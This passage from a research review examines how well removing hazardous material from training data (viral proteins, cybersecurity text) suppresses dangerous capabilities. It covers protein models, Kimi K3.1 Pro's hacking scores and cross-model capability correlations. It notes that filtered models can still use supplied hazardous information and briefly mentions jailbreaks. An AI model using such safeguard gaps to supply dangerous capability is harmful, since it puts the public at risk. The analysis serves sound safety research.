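A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract, whereas models with Circuit Breakers often failed to answer even when given it.

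A filtered model can still read a biology abstract and answer a question about it. This is a serious limitation for safety, since many models can now search the web. But it also suggests that filtering does less collateral damage than Circuit Breakers, which seem to impair reading on the subject as well as recall. Answering from the abstract is an easy test, however, because somebody with no training in biology should also be able to do it.

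Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't seem to prevent a model from recognising it. Barez and colleagues worried that a model without detailed knowledge of a danger might fail to notice it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the models trained with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered one. A subtle security flaw in a program may be harder to recognise, though, than a medical question, which is easy to identify from its vocabulary.

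### Viral proteins in models of five sizes

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models trained on proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by guessing hidden amino acids. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations, trained ESM-2 models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

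One study compared unfiltered models with models trained under four filters of increasing breadth. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries in the database. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8%.

The broadest filter raised the 650-million-weight model's error on viral proteins by 0.161, in the same logarithmic units as a language model's error per token. The error on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.006 at any model size. Filtering also made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The table shows how much the correlation between predicted and measured effects improved from the smallest model to the largest, with and without a filter that removed all viral proteins.

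| Proteins | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models because, as size increased, the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins than the filtered ones did. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models. This is the opposite of what a developer might have feared, which is that larger models would make up for the missing data and make filtering pointless.

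The filtered models filled in part of the gap, making about 36% of the improvement on viral mutations (margin of error 13% to 60%) without seeing any viral proteins in training. They must have learned this from other proteins. At the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than it harmed predictions of its fitness, or how well it performs its function. One possible reason is that all proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can learn about stability from any of them.

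A third test measured how well models predicted which parts of a folded protein touch each other. The largest model's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 on non-viral proteins. The rise may have occurred because the same amount of training covered fewer kinds of protein.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of the 650-million-weight model, performance fell mainly on those families and hardly changed on the others. Most of the exceptions were families with few test sequences, where the estimates are least reliable. This is the most informative comparison for collateral damage, because proteins from other viruses are about as close to the removed material as adjacent knowledge can be. The result also implies that the model couldn't learn much about a missing family from the families it was trained on, as one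 would expect if the links between them are weak.

The loss on viral proteins varied widely between families. In the 3-billion-weight model, retroviruses alone accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in error among families with at least 20 test sequences. They were also the only family where the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse, and two other families showed almost no loss. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so there was more performance for filtering to remove.

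The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for less time than the original ESM-2. The filtering effect was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have increased it. Further training on the removed proteins also reversed the loss of capability, which weakens filtering as a safeguard but doesn't affect what the experiment shows about collateral damage.

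Protein databases are unusually well suited to filtering. Each entry lists the organism it came from, which gives the developer nearly perfect labels, and viral sequences aren't mixed with general biology. Text about virology has neither advantage. The experiment shows that a network can learn one part of a field without learning the adjacent part when the data divide cleanly, but it provides much less evidence about how cleanly ordinary writing can be divided.

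### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a far larger model after removing some of its training data on cyberattacks. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the later stages in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a huge collection of text. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the computer scientist Andreas Maier, summarises the company's account of its security measures (Maier, 2026). Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. It traced the rise to security material in the text used in an intermediate stage of training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

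Moonshot tested the effect of the removal using recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33%. The table lists these figures alongside Moonshot's scores for ordinary programming, where published for the same version.

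| Version | Hacking test | Long coding tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 55.95% | – |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

Removing the security material lowered the new model's score on the hacking test by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The removal had a real effect, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But as Maier points out, 81% is still a high score for a model whose weights Moonshot had promised to let anyone download.

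The released Kimi model is good at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line tasks, close to the 66.4% that Moonshot AI gives for Claude Opus 5.5 and above the 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 67% for the Kimi model in its own run, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

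These scores rule out a collapse in coding ability but not a smaller loss from the removal, because the released model also had far more post-training than Kimi K3, which could hide one. If the removal lowered the score on long coding tasks by three points, the model would have scored 64.2% without it, and the released version would still look like an improvement. Measuring the loss requires comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro on the same ordinary coding tests.

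Moonshot built the model on Kimi K3, which had already learned from its original training text, and removed security material only from the later stages of training. We therefore can't infer from the remaining 81% how well a model would hack if it had never read about computer security.

### Why facts and skills might differ

Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data reduced the score on one biology test to the level of guessing, while removing security material lowered a hacking score by less than ten points. These results might mean that a developer can filter out facts but not skills. There is a plausible explanation for such a difference, though it is still conjecture.

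O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific and engineering facts because each one appears in only a small share of documents. They contrast these facts with tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge and which filtering has not reliably suppressed. They did not study hacking, but their reasoning could extend to it, since finding a flaw in a program depends on understanding code, following its logic and trying things patiently, and a model can learn all of this from ordinary programming. Anthropic has said that hacking skill followed from general improvements in its Mythos model, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, a filter thorough enough to prevent hacking would also have to remove a great deal of useful programming text, causing severe collateral damage.

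The evidence for a difference between the two fields is weak, however, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the filtered biology models, and a larger model may need a smaller amount of specialised text to acquire the same ability. Kimi K3 had also trained on text that Moonshot's later removal didn't cover.

The tests also measured different things. WMDP mostly tests recall. Moonshot's test gave the model the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. This is closer to the test in which O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract in the prompt, where the filtered biology models also did well. Some of the apparent difference between biology and hacking could therefore come from comparing tests of recalling information with tests of using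 it.

Software may also be easier to learn by trial and error. An agent can run a program, see the result and try again within seconds, while a biologist may wait days for the result of an experiment that takes manual skill to do properly. This could make missing knowledge easier to replace in computing than in biology, but none of these studies tested the idea.

Security and biology both involve facts and skills. A security expert remembers particular flaws, and a biologist has to work out why an experiment failed. If the important division is between recall and problem solving, filtering should work best against dangers that depend on a few obscure details in either field. It should work worst against dangerous tasks that a capable model can work out from general principles when given the relevant material.

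## Whether dangerous and general abilities rise together across models

Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at hacking as Moonshot continued its post-training, and Anthropic has said that Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements. Other models that score well on general tests also tend to score well on tests of hazardous knowledge. This correlation across models doesn't show that both abilities depend on the same parts of any one network, or that removing one must damage the other. Geneticists face a similar problem when they try to infer from measurements of many animals what the animals' genes have in common.

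### The correlation for WMDP

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including MMLU, mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and put every test on the same scale. Each model's capability score is its value on the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most.

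The table shows the rank correlations of this score and of training compute with accuracy on WMDP. The paper reports them as negative because it reverses WMDP scores so that higher means safer.

| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute | Product of the compute correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.80 |
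| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.83 |

These correlations are strong, but an ordinary general test would correlate about as strongly. The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 general tests, so a typical one has a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 0.84, with it. WMDP therefore behaves much like another test of general knowledge. Safety tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, instead had negative correlations with general capability, between −0.28 and −0.43.

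Training compute could explain nearly all of the relationship. If two scores are related only because both rise with compute, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with compute. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between compute and general capability for base models, which have not yet had chat training, and describe the correlation for chat models as similarly strong. Multiplying 0.965 by each compute correlation gives the last column, which nearly matches the first. This calculation is rough because it mixes figures for base and chat models, and because compute estimates were available for only 21 of the 26 chat models.

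Even a perfect correlation between dangerous and general abilities across models wouldn't show whether the abilities are separate inside a model. Extra compute could produce the same correlation by improving shared features that help with both virology and everything else, or by improving many separate parts of the network at once.

### One main component

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger group of models. Their first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. They interpret these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

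Psychologists have long studied the same pattern in people, since those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. The term doesn't imply that anyone has found a single mechanism behind those correlations.

More recent analyses still find one main component, though its size varies widely. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single capability index, using a statistical method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) that can compare models even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) finds that the first component accounts for about half of the variance in the data behind the index.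 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models, *Messier* (2026) studies models working as agents, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the main component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 general benchmarks | Nearly 80% |
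| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 general benchmarks | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 general benchmarks | 75% |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | 54.8% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95.25% |

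These percentages may sound like discoveries about hidden structure, but they largely restate how strongly the tests correlate with one another. For $b$ tests with an average correlation of $\bar r$, the first component's share of the variance is roughly

$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,\bar r}{b}$$

The general tests that Ren and colleagues used have an average correlation of 0.675. For 12 tests with that correlation, the formula gives 70%, almost exactly the share they report.

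These percentages also depend on which models and tests are used. The 95.25% for cybersecurity comes from only ten models, and a few very strong or very weak ones could produce most of it. In *Messier*, the share fell from 54.8% to between 25.0% and 33.5% when the analysis used models' rankings on individual benchmarks instead of scores for groups of benchmarks. Grouping benchmarks averages out some of their peculiarities, which makes models look more uniformly good or bad. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that the first component explains 79.4% of the variance in a set of economic benchmarks, but warns that principal components mix noise from individual tests with the ability the tests share.

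Including models from many years also raises the correlations. Epoch AI calculates a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so scores on these benchmarks will correlate even if the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities.

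### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that one ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work to improve, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

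The second component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the agentic end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 is at the other end. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, apparently without making its models equally exceptional at mathematics. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

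In the deep world, a developer could remove a dangerous skill only by making the model worse at everything. Removal is more promising in the contingent world, but not necessarily easy. Two abilities could require different training data and still end up in the same weights, as unrelated tasks often did in Michaud and colleagues' small networks.

### Cheverud's conjecture

A correlation between abilities across models is like a phenotypic correlation between animals' traits, which combines the effects of genes and circumstances. Models differ in size, data and training all at once, and the correlation combines the effects of all three. The overlap between abilities inside a single model is like the genetic correlation, because it helps determine what else changes when a developer changes one ability.

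Genetic correlations are hard to estimate, so in 1988 the biologist James Cheverud proposed using phenotypic ones instead. This idea, now known as *Cheverud's conjecture*, has done well in some tests and badly in others.

Its best result comes from a study of 108,035 British volunteers. *Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations* (Sodini, Kemper and colleagues, 2018) split them into two halves and compared the phenotypic correlations in one half with the genetic correlations in the other, using 17 traits that included height, weight, blood pressure and reaction time. Across the 136 pairs of traits, the two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.97 with each other. The average difference was 0.06 and the largest was 0.24.

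Phenotypic correlations worked as a substitute for genetic ones in the British data even though the traits' average heritability was only 0.20, counting just the common DNA variants in the study. When two traits both have a heritability of 0.2, their phenotypic correlation is 20% of the genetic correlation plus 80% of the environmental one. With a heritability of 0.8, the proportions reverse. The substitution worked despite the low heritability because the environmental correlations closely resembled the genetic ones. Cheverud's explanation is that diet, illness and other circumstances mostly affect the body through the same developmental pathways as genes do.

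Substituting phenotypic correlations for genetic ones works less well when circumstances and genes act differently, or when the genetic estimates are poor. Sodini and colleagues describe an earlier review of animal behaviour, which found that phenotypic correlations usually had the same sign as the genetic ones but differed from them by 0.27 on average. In *Genomic Heritabilities and Correlations of 17 Traits Related to Obesity*, a study of Japanese people, each of the three least heritable traits had at least one pairing with another trait in which the two correlations differed by more than 0.3. Some of these gaps may be errors in the genetic estimates, which tend to be imprecise when heritability is low.

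Body size can also inflate phenotypic correlations. In *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*, Crespel, Lindström and colleagues (2024) measured about 800 zebrafish from 36 families. Standard metabolic rate, which reflects the energy needed to stay alive, correlated at 0.68 with maximum metabolic rate. After the researchers adjusted for body mass, the correlation fell to 0.23, so most of the original relationship came from bigger fish using more energy.

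Phenotypic correlations in the zebrafish usually had the same sign as the genetic ones but predicted their size poorly. Metabolic rates were phenotypically correlated with swimming and with several kinds of behaviour, but none of the corresponding genetic correlations was statistically significant. The standard errors were often between 0.3 and 0.5, however, so the study could easily have missed real genetic correlations.

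### Whether the substitution works for language models

Cheverud's conjecture would carry over only if the factors that make one model better than another acted through the same internal structure that spreads damage during unlearning. There is little reason to expect this, because a bigger training budget improves almost everything a model does, much as a bigger body raises both metabolic rates.

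Suppose a company builds each of its models from two separate networks, one for virology and one for everything else, and makes both bigger every year. Virology ability and general ability would be almost perfectly correlated across its models. Yet the company could delete the virology network from any model without affecting the other network.

Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered protein models got better at viral and non-viral proteins together as they grew, yet filtering out the viral proteins hardly affected performance on the non-viral ones. In this case, the shared trend would have been a very misleading guide to how much damage removal would do.

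Comparing models with similar compute would help, as adjusting for body mass did in the zebrafish, but the models could still differ in the training data their developers chose. A developer who includes more scientific papers will probably get a model that is better at both virology and chemistry, whether or not the two subjects share weights. Models from the same family also aren't independent evidence, because they tend to share data and design.

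The analogy also has a deeper problem, because a genetic correlation describes a population, whereas the overlap inside a network describes a single model. The genetic correlation is one component of the phenotypic correlation, so a known formula relates the two, but no comparable formula relates the overlap inside a network to the correlation across models. Biologists could test Cheverud's conjecture because they had estimates of both genetic and phenotypic correlations for the same traits. Nobody appears to have made the equivalent comparison for language models.

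### Models that depart from the trend

Although the correlation says little about how dangerous and general knowledge are stored, it does give a developer a rough idea of what WMDP score to expect from a model with a given level of general capability. With a correlation of 0.875, the spread of biology scores among equally capable models should be about

$$\sqrt{1-0.875^2}\approx0.48$$

times the spread among all models. If the standard deviation for all models were 12 points, it would be about 6 points for equally capable ones. The fall of about 32 points that Li and colleagues produced in Zephyr-7B, with hardly any change in its MMLU average, would therefore take the model far off the trend.

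Such a model shows that a high general score doesn't require a high hazardous-knowledge score, even if the two almost always go together. If one developer succeeded in removing hazardous knowledge, the correlation across the industry's models would barely change. Similarly, selection made two parts of the radish flower diverge without weakening the correlation between them.

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are better evidence than Zephyr that the knowledge is separable, because representation misdirection may only suppress it.

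A model can also lose hazardous knowledge and stay on the trend if its general ability falls too. In Ronchetti's experiments, Granite became worse at both WMDP and MMLU. Judged by WMDP alone, the method would seem to have worked.

The trend is most useful when a model has no untreated version to compare with, as with the open-weight model for which OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data. A score far below those of equally capable models would suggest the filter had a substantial effect. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because models also depart from the trend for ordinary reasons, as the Claude models do in Epoch AI's data.

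When an untreated version of a model exists, comparing it with the treated version is much more informative. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant as one way to keep general capability from distorting judgements of safety methods. Moonshot did this for hacking with its two versions of K3.1 Pro, which differed by 9.5 points. A comparison with other companies' models could easily have missed that difference.
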